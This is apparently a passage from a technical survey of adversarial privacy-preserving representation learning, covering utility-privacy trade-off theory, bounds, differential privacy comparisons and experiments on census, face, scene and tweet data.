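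| q | T's accuracy | I(Y;Z) | Best adversary's accuracy | I(S;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.693 | 80% | 0.193 |
| 0.2 | 84% | 0.253 | 64% | 0.040 |
| 0.375 | 70% | 0.082 | 50% | 0 |

S and Y agree for 80 people in 100. At q = 0.375, E flips the bit for 30 of those 80, so Z matches S for 50 people and differs from it for the other 50. This hides S completely but lowers accuracy on Y by 30 points. Flipping more often reduces both accuracy and privacy. At q = 1, Z is always the opposite of S, so an adversary can recover S every time by inverting Z.

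The flips have to be random. Any deterministic encoder that reduces A to guessing here, such as one that outputs whether Y and S agree, also reduces T to guessing. *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Networks* (Tripathy, Wang and Ishwar, 2017) criticises earlier adversarial methods for considering only deterministic encoders, which generally miss the best trade-off. A network can randomise its output by taking noise as an extra input, as a generator does.

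E does worse if it sees only Y, because it must then flip Y with the same probability r whether or not Y matches S. T's accuracy is then 1 − r, and A's is 0.8 − 0.6r. *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy* (Huang, Kairouz and colleagues, 2017) derives this result for a private bit that, like S, differs from the public bit with a fixed probability, and proves that no encoder that sees only the public bit does better. When T's accuracy is 70%, A's is 62%, instead of the 50% possible when E also sees S. A's accuracy falls to 50% only when T's does too.

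### How the solution depends on α

The objective −I(Y;Z) + α I(S;Z) picks one q for each α.

| α | Best q | T's accuracy | Best adversary's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.87 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.215 | 83% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.305 | 76% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.345 | 72% | 52% |

As α passes 2.87, the best q jumps from 0 to about 0.2. No α makes q = 0.1 the best choice, although someone might want the accuracies it gives, 92% for T and 72% for A. The weighted sum of two fixed losses had the same defect when the losses were not convex. Releasing Y unchanged remains a local minimum at every α, because the first few flips destroy much more information about Y than they hide about S. At α = 3, gradient steps that start from a q below about 0.03 lead back to 0.

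Giving E a third possible output removes the jump. Suppose that when Y = S, E outputs a blank with probability 2q instead of flipping the bit with probability q. T and A are right half the time when they guess from a blank, so both accuracies stay the same. But T can now predict Y with certainty from every other output, which lowers its cross-entropy. With no leakage, I(Y;Z) is 0.277 instead of 0.082. The best probability of a blank stays at 0 until α reaches 1.47, then rises smoothly to 0.40 at α = 2 and 0.63 at α = 4, and approaches 0.75 as α grows.

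If Y and S are unrelated, utility and privacy do not conflict. Xie and colleagues call this a win-win equilibrium. For example, if Y and S are bits that agree half the time, releasing Y reveals nothing about S, and every positive α gives the same solution. In a competing equilibrium, S helps to predict Y, as age may help to predict savings, and the outcome depends on α.

The opposite extreme is a private attribute that is identical to the wanted label. The objective is then (α − 1) I(Y;Z), so the best encoder keeps all information about the label if α is below 1 and none if α is above 1. At α = 1 all encoders are equally good. Azam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for their version of the game. When a task head and an adversary both predict the same label, the larger of their weights determines whether the encoder keeps or removes it. When they ran such a case with equal weights,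 training failed to balance the two goals.

### Fooling one adversary and hiding the attribute

These solutions assume that A adapts fully to every change in E. If A is frozen instead, the encoder's best choice can be the worst one for privacy. Suppose A is frozen at its best response to q = 0, so that it gives an 80% probability to S being equal to Z. If E optimizes only the privacy term, it chooses q = 1, which makes A wrong every time and raises its loss from 0.50 to 1.61. But Z then determines S, so A's loss falls to zero once it retrains.

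Romanelli and colleagues describe the same problem with two users, Alice and Bob, at locations a and b. If A has learned that a means Alice and b means Bob, the network that hides locations can fool it by swapping the two locations. A then learns the new rule, the network swaps them back, and training never settles. Training could settle if the network reported a for both users, but the payoff from fooling the current A doesn't lead it to do that.

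One remedy is to change what E maximises while keeping A's loss the same. Roy and Boddeti give an example with three classes, where the first class is correct for two records and A's output is (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) for one and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) for the other. A's loss is the same for both records, but only the second output is uniform. Their encoder therefore maximises the entropy of A's output. E no longer needs to know S, so it can also train on records without a private label, and the game is no longer zero-sum. Pittaluga and colleagues train the encoder towards the opposite of whatever A predicts, which lowers A's confidence whether A is right or wrong. Romanelli and colleagues replace A's accuracy with the mutual information between the true and predicted identities, which is as high for an adversary that always mistakes Alice for Bob and Bob for Alice as for one that is always right.

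### Point by point against the GAN

| | GAN | Utility and privacy game |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the opponent | Is this image real or generated? | What is this person's S? |
| Target | The data distribution, which never moves | None; the groups can meet anywhere |
| Ideal solution | p_g = p_data | Depends on α |
| Ways to defeat the opponent | Only p_g = p_data | Any Z that is independent of S, including a constant |
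| Opponent's output at the solution | 0.5 for every image | p(S\|Z), often better than guessing |
| Ideal problem | Convex in p_g | A difference of convex functions |

Only the task loss prevents the encoder from outputting the same Z for everyone, which would be useless. In a GAN, the discriminator itself enforces quality, since it can easily detect a generator that always makes the same image. Pittaluga and colleagues also tried a generic term that requires each number in Z to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, which rules out a constant Z without specifying a task.

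Training can succeed even if the adversary does better than chance. In the two-bit example with α = 3, the best adversary is right 63% of the time at the solution. An accuracy of 50% would mean that E had hidden more than is optimal for α = 3, or that A had not finished learning.

Even for a given α, the solution determines only how much Z reveals, not its form. Swapping 0 and 1 in the two-bit example changes none of the accuracies, so at least two encoders are always equally good. By contrast, a GAN's solution leaves open only which noise vector produces which image.

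Convexity fails because T and E both minimize the objective. For fixed T and A, the objective is linear in the encoder's probabilities p(z|x), so maximizing over A gives a convex function, as in the convergence proof by Goodfellow and colleagues. But minimizing over T takes the lowest of many linear functions, which gives a concave one. The encoder's objective is the sum of the two, α I(S;Z) − I(Y;Z). Both mutual informations are convex in p(z|x), so a weighted difference of them can have several local minima, like the two in the flipping example.

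Makhdoumi and colleagues called their version of this problem the privacy funnel. It minimises I(S;Z) subject to a minimum on I(X;Z), so utility is information about the whole record instead of about one label. Their algorithm starts with Z = X and repeatedly merges the two values of Z whose merger reduces I(S;Z) the most, until any further merger would push I(X;Z) below the minimum. It chooses the best merger available at each step, but the final Z may not be optimal.

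Huang and El Gamal (2024), in *An Efficient Difference-of-Convex Solver for Privacy Funnel*, minimise I(S;Z) − β I(X;Z), where β is the weight on usefulness. They repeatedly replace the concave part with its tangent at the current point, then minimise the resulting convex function. The loss never rises, but the method guarantees only a stationary point, so they restarted it ten times from random encoders for each setting. On a small example with three-valued variables, it found all the trade-offs that the merging method found and others that merging can't reach. The guarantee requires known probabilities, which a neural encoder trained on samples doesn't have. Such an encoder also faces a limited adversary, and its weights change p(z|x) only indirectly.

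### Limiting distortion instead of adding a task loss

A person who releases data may not know what others will use it for, and then there is no Y to train T on. Two methods from 2017 drop the task head and limit how far the released data may differ from the original. Huang, Kairouz and colleagues call theirs generative adversarial privacy:

min over E of max over A of −L_adv(E, A), subject to Mean d(Z, X) ≤ δ

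Here d measures the distortion, such as the share of flipped bits, and δ is the most the designer allows. Without T, the objective has no minimum over linear functions that could make it non-convex. The average distortion is linear in the encoder's probabilities and I(S;Z) is convex in them, so the ideal problem is convex.

In the two-bit example, a limit on how often Z may differ from Y makes every q reachable. If the limit is a share δ of cases, E uses all of it and sets q = δ/0.8, so δ = 0.08 gives q = 0.1, which no α could produce. Tripathy and colleagues give the lowest possible leakage under such a limit, and the flipping encoder attains it. The leakage falls to zero at δ = 0.3.

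The choice of loss for A determines the kind of attacker that the method guards against.

| A's loss | Best adversary | What E minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The average S given Z | How much Z reduces the error of an estimate of S |
| 1 if wrong, 0 if right | The most likely S given Z | The chance of a correct guess |
| Cross-entropy | The probabilities p(S\|Z) | I(S;Z) |

The chance of a correct guess is the easiest of these to interpret, but it gives no useful gradient because a small change in A's parameters usually changes no guesses. Huang, Kairouz and colleagues therefore trained with cross-entropy and then tested the result against the best possible guesser. They enforced the distortion limit by penalizing any excess, and increased the weight of the penalty during training. The trained networks matched the best encoder in two simple models where it could be calculated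 exactly. One model has a pair of bits, and in the other X follows a different normal distribution for each value of S.

Tripathy and colleagues independently developed the other method, Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Networks (PPAN). Its basic version adds the average distortion, weighted by λ, to the objective, and another version penalises only distortion above a chosen limit. The adversary A outputs a distribution over S, so S can be a number or a list of numbers as well as a category. In one test, S and Y each had ten possible values and agreed 60% of the time. With 1,000 training examples, PPAN came close to the theoretical optimum without knowing the underlying probabilities.

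They also trained PPAN to hide which digit a handwritten image shows while changing the pixels as little as possible. As they lowered λ, the outputs went from accurate copies to unrecognisable shapes, and some looked like a different digit. They then added a GAN discriminator that compared the outputs with real images, so one network trained against both kinds of opponent. The outputs became cleaner digits and changed more abruptly from the original digit to a different one. The discriminator pushes the outputs towards the distribution of real digits, and A pushes them away from any pattern that identifies the original, so the network can do well against both by producing a clear picture of the wrong digit.

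Distortion is a crude measure of usefulness, because changing a few pixels around the mouth can remove a smile, while changing the entire background leaves it intact. But making a representation independent of S protects every later use, since Kairouz and colleagues proved that the predictions of any classifier trained on it are then independent of S too. Their version of the game can combine the distortion limit with a task loss, for a designer who knows one use of the data but not the others. Adding the task loss makes the objective depend on T again, so it is again a difference of convex functions.

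## How much utility and privacy can be had together

In the two-bit example, completely hiding S lowered the task head's accuracy from 100% to 70%. No training method could have avoided this loss, because when Y and S are related, the data limit how useful and how private a representation can be at the same time.

### Hiding one named attribute

*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) measures leakage by the adversary's advantage, which is the difference between the share of people with S = 1 for whom it guesses S = 1 and the share of other people for whom it makes the same guess. Adv is the largest advantage that any classifier can get from Z. It is 0 if Z hides S completely and 1 if Z reveals S completely. When the two groups are equally large, the best adversary is right with probability 1/2 + Adv/2.

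They proved that

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½ (√JSD(Y₀, Y₁) − √Adv)²

Err₀ and Err₁ are the task head's error rates in the groups with S = 0 and S = 1. Y₀ and Y₁ are the distributions of Y in those groups, and the JSD is in bits, so its maximum is 1. The bound assumes that Y and S each have two values, that T sees only Z, and that Adv is at most the JSD. Adv must also be taken over every possible classifier, not just the adversary used in training. Under these conditions, the bound holds for any network size, amount of data or training method.

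The proof relies on the triangle inequality for √JSD, which means that the direct distance between two distributions is never more than the length of a path through others. The path here goes from the true labels in one group to T's predictions for that group, then to its predictions for the other group, and finally to the true labels there. The first and last steps are at most √Err₀ and √Err₁. The middle step is at most √Adv, because T computes its predictions from Z and so cannot separate the groups better than the best adversary does. The three steps must add up to at least √JSD(Y₀, Y₁), and rearranging gives the bound.

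Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a stronger bound with a simpler argument:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ gap − Adv

The gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of Y = 1. Suppose 80% of one group smile and 20% of the other. If Z hides S, T must predict "smiling" equally often in both groups. Whatever that common rate is, T's error rates in the two groups add up to at least 60%. For example, if T predicts "smiling" for half of each group, it is wrong for at least 30% of each. If Z leaks something about S, the rates at which T predicts "smiling" in the two groups can differ by at most Adv, so this minimum can fall by at most Adv.

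The table compares the two bounds when Z hides S completely and each value of Y and S is equally common.

| Y and S agree | JSD (bits) | Bound of Zhao, Tian and colleagues | Bound of Zhao and Gordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time (independent) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% of the time | 0.278 | 0.139 | 0.6 |
| Always (identical) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If Y and S are independent, neither bound limits utility. If they are identical, T can do no better than predict the same label for everyone, which is right for all of one group and wrong for all of the other. Zhao and Gordon's bound is exact in this case. It is always at least twice the other bound, because the JSD in bits never exceeds the gap.

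It is also exact for the two-bit example. When E flips the bit with probability q in the cases where Y = S, the error rates add up to 1.6q and the advantage is 0.6 − 1.6q. The sum of the error rates and the advantage is therefore 0.6 for every q up to 0.375, so any reduction in the advantage raises the total error by the same amount.

An ideal GAN has no conflict like the one between utility and privacy, since the generator fully reaches its goal when p_g equals p_data. In the utility and privacy game, larger networks and more data can bring an encoder closer to the limit on how much of both it can achieve, but they can't change that limit. It depends only on the population, the task and the private attribute.

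### How close real encoders come to the limit

Zhao and Gordon tested their bound on the Adult dataset, which contains about 45,000 records from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and S is gender. In the dataset, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn that much, so the gap is 0.197. Zhao and Gordon trained networks against an adversary, varying the weight on its loss. The last column is the gap minus the difference in T's prediction rates, which is the lowest possible sum of errors for those predictions.

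| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Err₀ + Err₁ | Difference in prediction rates | Lowest possible Err₀ + Err₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The errors stay well above the limit, mainly because income is hard to predict from census answers even without an adversary. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 raised the limit by only 0.004 but the errors by 0.065, so almost none of the increase in error is due to the data. The difference in prediction rates concerns only T's output, and an adversary that reads Z directly may have a larger advantage.

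Zhao, Tian and colleagues used the same dataset to hide whether a person is over 35. With a gradient reversal layer and a weight of 5, the adversary's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.8%, slightly below the 54.6% from always guessing the larger group. T's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 84.2%. About 12% of the younger group and 35% of the older group have high incomes, so by Zhao and Gordon's argument, accuracy can be at most 89.4% if Z hides age completely. The network was below that limit even without an adversary, so it had room to hide age with little loss of accuracy. An attacker trained afterwards may still recover more about age than this adversary did.

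### The limits in terms of information

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculated the two ends of the frontier for a yes-or-no Y and S that the input X determines exactly:

- If Z hides S completely, I(Y;Z) is at most H(Y) − gap × H(S).
- If Z keeps all information about Y, I(S;Z) is at least I(S;Y).

The first limit holds because every value of Z must be equally common in both groups. For a share of people equal to the gap, Z has to mix those with Y = 1 from one group with those with Y = 0 from the other. Among these people, knowing Y would reveal S, so Z must leave T as uncertain about Y as about S. The second limit holds because anyone who can recover Y from Z can use Y to guess S.

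In the two-bit example, the frontier runs from 0.277 nats about Y with no leakage to all 0.693 nats about Y with a leakage of 0.193. An encoder that sometimes outputs a blank can reach either end, depending on how often it does so. Switching at random between the encoders at the two ends gives every point on the straight line between them, but the frontier can be better than this line. An encoder that outputs a blank in 40% of the cases where Y = S keeps 0.471 nats about Y and leaks 0.059, while switching would leak 0.090 for the same information about Y.

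Allowing a little leakage can make much more utility possible. Zhao, Dan and colleagues also derived the frontier for numerical Y and S. If their correlation is 0.6 and Z hides S completely, Z can explain at most 64% of the variance in Y. If Z may explain 10% of the variance in S, this limit rises to 90%. The limit is exact when the input features follow a bell curve.

Sometimes no useful representation hides S completely. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) gives a condition for one to exist. In essence, there must be a way to change how often different inputs occur that changes the distribution of Y but not that of S. The condition fails in the two-bit example when the encoder sees only Y, because changing how often Y = 1 occurs also changes how often S = 1 occurs.

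Hiding S reduces utility only slightly if utility means information about the whole record rather than about one task. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that a representation independent of S can keep at most H(X|S), the uncertainty about the record once S is known. With 1,024 equally likely records, half in each group, this is 6.24 of the 6.93 nats. An encoder can reach this limit by pairing each record in one group with a record in the other and releasing only the pair's number. However, if each pair contains one person who smiles and one who doesn't, this encoder keeps 90% of the information but is useless for predicting smiles.

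### Hiding everything except the task

Some researchers wanted a representation that serves the intended task and reveals nothing else, which is a stronger goal than hiding one attribute. They called this least-privilege learning, after the security rule that a program should have only the access it needs. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) first defined the idea formally.

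Anyone who receives Z to predict Y will learn roughly what Y is, and Y may reveal something about S. This is called the fundamental leakage of the task, and it is measured as an attacker's accuracy in guessing S from Y alone. In a set of face photos, for example, the label "attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with the label "male", so a user who agrees to reveal the first label also reveals something about the second.

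A representation therefore satisfies the least-privilege principle with leakage at most γ if, for every attribute S,

Pr[correct guess of S from Z and Y] ≤ 2^γ × Pr[correct guess of S from Y]

S can be anything that depends on X and Y, including a feature nobody has named. When γ = 0, Z reveals nothing beyond what Y already reveals.

They measure utility on the same scale, as log₂ of the factor by which Z raises the best chance of guessing Y correctly. If half the photos show a smile and T is right 90% of the time, the factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the utility is 0.85 bits.

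The theorem assumes that every label has a positive probability for every input, so no photo is certain to be labeled "smiling" or certain not to be. Under this assumption, if an encoder's leakage is at most γ, its utility is also at most γ. An encoder that gives 90% accuracy on smiling must therefore multiply an attacker's chance of guessing some attribute by at least 1.8, compared with guessing from the label alone. Leakage is exactly zero only if Z is constant or pure noise.

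### Why leakage is at least as large as utility

The proof compares both quantities with a single number:

K = Σ_z max_x p(z|x)

K is the sum, over all possible outputs z, of the highest probability with which any input produces z. K is 1 if Z does not depend on the input, and 2 if Z is an exact copy of one bit of the input.

First, T's improvement factor is at most K. The probability that label y and output z occur together is at most p(y) times the largest p(z|x). Summing over all outputs shows that T's accuracy is at most K times the accuracy of guessing without Z, which is the probability of the most common label.

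Second, Z makes some attribute K times easier to guess. Let S be the identity of the input, with common inputs divided at random into parts so that all N parts are equally likely. A guess made without seeing z is right with probability 1/N. An attacker who sees z finds the input most likely to produce z, guesses one of its parts, and is right with probability K/N.

Third, knowing Y doesn't help the blind guesser enough to reduce this factor. Under the assumption, every input remains possible whatever the label is, so the maximum in K still covers every input. If a label ruled some out, the maximum could shrink. Dividing the inputs into equally likely parts separately for each label again gives a factor of K. The leakage is therefore log₂ K, and the utility cannot exceed it.

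For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of photo, a and b. People smile in 90% of photos of kind a and 10% of kind b, and Z gives the kind. T is right 90% of the time, and K is 2. Among smiling people, the proof divides kind a into nine parts and keeps kind b as a single part. An attacker who knows only that a person smiles guesses the part correctly 10% of the time. With Z, the attacker is right one time in nine for kind a and always for kind b, which averages 20% because 90% of smiling people are of kind a. The leakage is 1 bit, more than the utility of 0.85 bits.

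### When the label is certain, and when it is nearly certain

If Y is a deterministic function of X, the encoder can compute Y and release only that. Utility is then as high as possible, and Z reveals nothing beyond Y. In the example, Y is a function of X if everyone in photos of kind a smiles and nobody in photos of kind b does. A smile then rules out kind b, so the third step of the proof fails.

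Stadler and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic for labels such as emotions and facial attributes, because people disagree about them. But if only 1% of the photos of each kind are exceptions, the leakage jumps from 0 to 1 bit. The jump comes from an attribute that an attacker guesses correctly 1% of the time from Y and 2% of the time with Z. For the more natural question of which kind a photo is, Z raises the attacker's accuracy only from 99% to 100%.

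The theorem therefore rules out hiding everything but the task, but it doesn't show that a particular sensitive attribute, such as race, must leak. Stadler and colleagues suggest that limiting the attributes an attacker may target could allow a better trade-off. Determining whether ordinary attributes leak in practice requires experiments.

### Experiments with censored encoders

Stadler and colleagues trained image classifiers on LFWA+, 13,143 face photos with labels for many attributes. They chose 12 attributes that are open to interpretation and used each in turn as the task. One attacker guessed the other attributes from the task label alone. A second attacker also saw the network's last hidden layer and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on the 20% of photos set aside for it. They ran each experiment five times.

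With ordinary training, every task had at least one other attribute for which the attacker's gain from Z was larger than the task's utility. For example, a network trained to detect smiling helped the attacker infer whether a person was white, and one trained to recognise oval faces revealed gender.

They then retrained each network with a gradient reversal layer and a weight of 100 to hide the attribute that had leaked the most. Leakage of that attribute fell, but another attribute leaked more, and every task still had at least one attribute whose leakage exceeded the utility. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect.

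| Data and encoder | Task | Attributes whose leakage exceeded utility |
|---|---|---|
| LFWA+ photos, ordinary training | 12 facial attributes | At least one for every task |
| LFWA+ photos, gradient reversal | 12 facial attributes | At least one for every task |
| Adult, maximum-entropy adversary | Income | 2 of the 4 tested |
| 5.2 million Texas hospital records, ordinary training | Each attribute in turn | At least one for every task |

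The maximum-entropy encoder in the third row uses Roy and Boddeti's method. The four attributes were age, education, race and sex, which are ordinary attributes, unlike the artificial ones in the proof, so the experiments add important evidence. However, comparing leakage with utility can make leakage look worse than it is when most people share the same task label. If 90% do, even perfect predictions have a utility of only 0.15 bits, while leakage of an evenly split attribute can reach 1 bit.

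### Hiding an attribute and hiding a person's participation

Privacy can also mean hiding whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The standard definition is differential privacy, which the US standards agency NIST describes as a way to quantify the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. Take any two datasets D₀ and D₁ that differ in one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set R of possible results,

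Pr[M(D₀) is in R] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D₁) is in R] + δ

With small ε and δ, adding or removing one person's data barely changes the result, so it is hard to tell from the result whether that person took part.

Neither kind of privacy implies the other. A differentially private classifier can learn from thousands of people how faces relate to age, then infer the age of someone who was not in the training data. An encoder can remove age from every representation while its weights still retain details of particular training photos. *RESFL* (2025), which uses gradient reversal to hide attributes, notes that its limits on leakage are not differential privacy guarantees for the training algorithm.

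A stricter version, local differential privacy, does protect attributes. It requires that the probabilities of any two inputs producing a given Z differ by a factor of at most 2^ε. Stadler and colleagues proved that this implies the least-privilege principle with γ = ε, and concluded that least-privilege learning cannot offer a better trade-off for utility. But two methods with the same upper limit on utility may not both reach it. Suppose X is one evenly split bit that almost determines Y, and E releases it with random flips. With γ = 0.5, E has to flip the bit 29% of the time, and T's accuracy is about 70%, which is close to the limit. Local differential privacy with ε = 0.5 requires flipping it 41% of the time, and accuracy falls to about 58%.

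Zhao, Tian and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on income and face data. The differentially private methods added either so much noise that they destroyed information about Y along with S, or so little that they preserved both. Adversarial training gave better trade-offs because it targets S specifically.

A GAN that copies the data distribution well offers neither kind of privacy. An exact copy preserves the relationship between S and the other variables, so an attacker can train a classifier on generated records and use it to infer S for real people. The generator can also reveal who was in the training set. The data distribution doesn't depend on any one record, but the generator learns from a finite sample, and it can do well against a limited discriminator by repeating a large enough set of training images, which publishes those people's records.

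Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, calculated how much privacy remains when a GAN generalises well. If it trains on m records and releases n samples, the δ in their guarantee grows in proportion to n/m. Publishing n of the original records at random gives the same rate, since each person has an n/m chance of exposure. For 100 samples from 10,000 records, this chance is 1%, whereas a meaningful guarantee needs a δ far below 1/m, which here is 0.01%.

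Lin, Sekar and Fanti's result for membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set, is more favourable. Even with unlimited generated samples, the attacker's advantage is at most proportional to 1/m^(1/4), where m is the number of training records, so 16 times as much training data halves the bound. This holds only if the attacker sees just the generated samples. *privGAN* (2020) describes an earlier attack that used a released discriminator and was almost 100% accurate in some cases, which fits the finding that discriminators can memorise training images. For stronger guarantees, Lin, Sekar and Fanti recommend methods such as differentially private gradient descent, which limits each record's effect on the gradient and adds noise. They warn that this noise can sometimes make the generated data useless.

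## How utility and privacy training fails, and how the failure is detected

Many encoders fall short of the limits imposed by the data because training goes wrong. An encoder may produce the same output for every input, or it and its adversary may circle the solution without converging. It may also defeat the adversary it trained against but still reveal S to an attacker who trains a new classifier after the encoder is frozen. The adversary's accuracy during training does not expose this last failure, so detecting it requires a separate test.

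### Collapse to a constant encoder

A constant Z hides S completely but is useless. Pittaluga and colleagues found that training often ended with one, even though a task loss or a requirement that Z vary should rule it out. Their encoder turned a photo of a place into a 28 by 28 grid with three numbers at each position. A normalisation layer near the output rescaled the numbers in each batch of photos to mean 0 and variance 1.

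The collapse began in earlier layers. A unit in these layers outputs max(0, u), where u is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If training pushes the constant far below zero, u is negative for every photo and the unit always outputs 0. Because max(0, u) is flat for negative u, no gradient reaches the unit's weights and it cannot recover. A unit whose weights shrink to 0 also gives the same output for every photo. Once this has happened to every unit in a layer, a later normalisation layer has no differences left to rescale.

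Pittaluga and colleagues therefore normalised the output of every layer and removed the constants, which keeps about half of the units active. Ordinary batch normalisation was not enough, because it pools its statistics over photos and positions. If an encoder outputs +1 on the left half of the grid and −1 on the right half for every photo, its output still has mean 0 and variance 1 by this measure. The encoder can produce this pattern even though its layers apply the same weights at every position, because they can detect the blank values that pad the border of the image. Normalising each position separately, over a batch of 128 photos, prevents such patterns, because a fixed pattern has no variance at any single position.

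| Normalisation inside the encoder | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Every output violated the variance requirement |
| Ordinary, without constants | 75% of the outputs had zero variance |
| Per position, with constants | No output had zero variance, but 90% had a variance below 0.5 |
| Per position, without constants | The outputs met the requirement |

The last version trained stably in all the reported experiments. It forces the outputs to differ between photos, but it does not make those differences useful. When an encoder was trained only to hide airfields, with no task head, a new classifier recognised car showrooms in its outputs 56.5% of the time, compared with 95.8% on the original photos. Chance is 50%.

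### Cycling in a game with three weights

E and A can also circle the solution, because E reverses the gradient that A follows. Roy and Boddeti demonstrated this with a game in which each network has one weight. E outputs Z = w₁x, A gives S = 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w₂Z)), and T gives Y = 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w₃Z)). The four records cover each combination of Y and S once, and all have x = 1. The input therefore gives no information about either label, so A and T do best by outputting 0.5. The solution they study is the point where all three weights are 0.

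They compared two objectives for E. Under the likelihood objective, E raises A's cross-entropy, as in the standard game. Under their entropy objective, E raises the entropy of A's output, which moves the output towards 0.5. With T's weight fixed at 0, the paths under the likelihood objective rotated around the solution, and those under the entropy objective converged to it.

The rates of change near the solution show why. With α = 1 and w₃ = 0 they are approximately as follows.

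| | Likelihood objective | Entropy objective |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of w₁ (encoder) | +w₁w₂²/4 | −w₁w₂²/4 |
| Rate of change of w₂ (adversary) | −w₁²w₂/4 | −w₁²w₂/4 |
| Rate of change of w₁² + w₂² | 0 | −w₁²w₂² |

Under the likelihood objective, the two players' effects on the distance from the solution cancel, as in the Dirac-GAN, so that distance never changes. Under the entropy objective, both weights shrink. If both start at 0.01, the entropy objective brings them to 0, while the likelihood objective moves them along a circle to w₁ = 0.014 and w₂ = 0. In these equations the motion along the circle stops when w₂ reaches 0, because A then outputs 0.5 whatever E does, although Roy and Boddeti describe it as cyclic. Under the entropy objective, the weights also stop changing once either is 0, so they reach the solution only if they start at the same size.

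T's loss can supply the missing friction. It adds −w₁w₃²/4 to the rate of change of w₁, so w₁ shrinks whenever |w₃| is larger than |w₂|. This fits Roy and Boddeti's observation that the likelihood objective converged only from starting points where w₃ was far from 0. When they gave A a score of Z² plus a constant, both objectives converged. Because x is the same in every record, the game has no private information to hide, so it gives evidence about how the players move but not about how much a real encoder leaks.

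Pittaluga and colleagues reduced the problem by slowing E's training. Over 860,000 steps, they kept A's learning rate at 10⁻⁴ and lowered E's from 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻⁵, so that A could adapt increasingly fast relative to E. This greatly affected how well a later attacker did.

### An encoder that beats only its own adversary

The clearest early demonstration of the third failure used the same scene photos. Pittaluga and colleagues trained encoders to hide whether a photo shows an army base while keeping airport terminals recognisable, and then swapped the two scenes in a second task. Half of the photos in each task showed the scene in question, so guessing is right 50% of the time. They trained E either with standard GAN updates, which push A towards the wrong label, or with their own method, the flipped-label loss. Then they froze E and trained new classifiers on its outputs.

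| Updates for E | Hidden scene | A's accuracy during training | Later attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | Army base | 51.1% | 84.3% |
| Standard GAN | Airport terminal | 50.1% | 84.5% |
| Flipped label | Army base | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| Flipped label | Airport terminal | 53.6% | 73.5% |

On the original photos, a classifier recognised army bases 98.3% of the time and airport terminals 96.7%. The standard updates thus removed only a modest part of the information, although A did little better than guessing. Judged by A alone, the standard updates looked slightly better than the flipped-label loss.

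An adversary that is confidently wrong still tells the groups apart, as in Romanelli and colleagues' example of Alice and Bob. Each time A relearns the rule, E can swap the groups again, so A's accuracy can hover around 50% even though S can still be predicted from Z. Once E stops changing, a new classifier can learn the rule.

The objectives behave differently when A is already wrong. For an attribute with two values, the table shows how strongly each objective pushes on the score that A gives to the true value. A minus sign means the push lowers the score.

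| A's probability for the true value | Likelihood | Wrong label (standard GAN) | Flipped label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.10 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 | +0.20 |

The first two objectives keep pushing down the probability A assigns to the correct label even after A has become wrong, and the likelihood objective pushes hardest when A is most wrong. The flipped-label loss uses the opposite of A's current prediction as its target, so its push reverses when that probability crosses 0.5. The entropy objective reverses at the same point but pushes less strongly. Both of these lead E towards representations on which A is unsure.

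Roy and Boddeti tested the entropy objective on photos of 38 people from the Extended Yale B set, with each photo lit from one of five directions. The task was to identify the person, and the private attribute was the direction of the light.

| Method | Lighting recovered | Person identified |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the original photos | 96% | 78% |
| Likelihood objective | 57% | 89% |
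| Entropy objective | 40% | 89% |

A random guess among five directions is right 20% of the time, so the lighting was still partly visible. The gain over the likelihood objective is also uncertain, because *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) lists 57% for the entropy objective on the same photos, which would make the two objectives equal. The experiment had only 190 training photos, so a later attacker had few examples to learn from.

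Experiments on text gave the same result. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentions another user, and used a gradient reversal layer to hide the tweeter's race, gender or age. They inferred race from location and wording. They balanced the data so that the private attribute was unrelated to the task and guessing it would be right half of the time. In all four settings, A's accuracy fell to about 50%.

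| Task | Private attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

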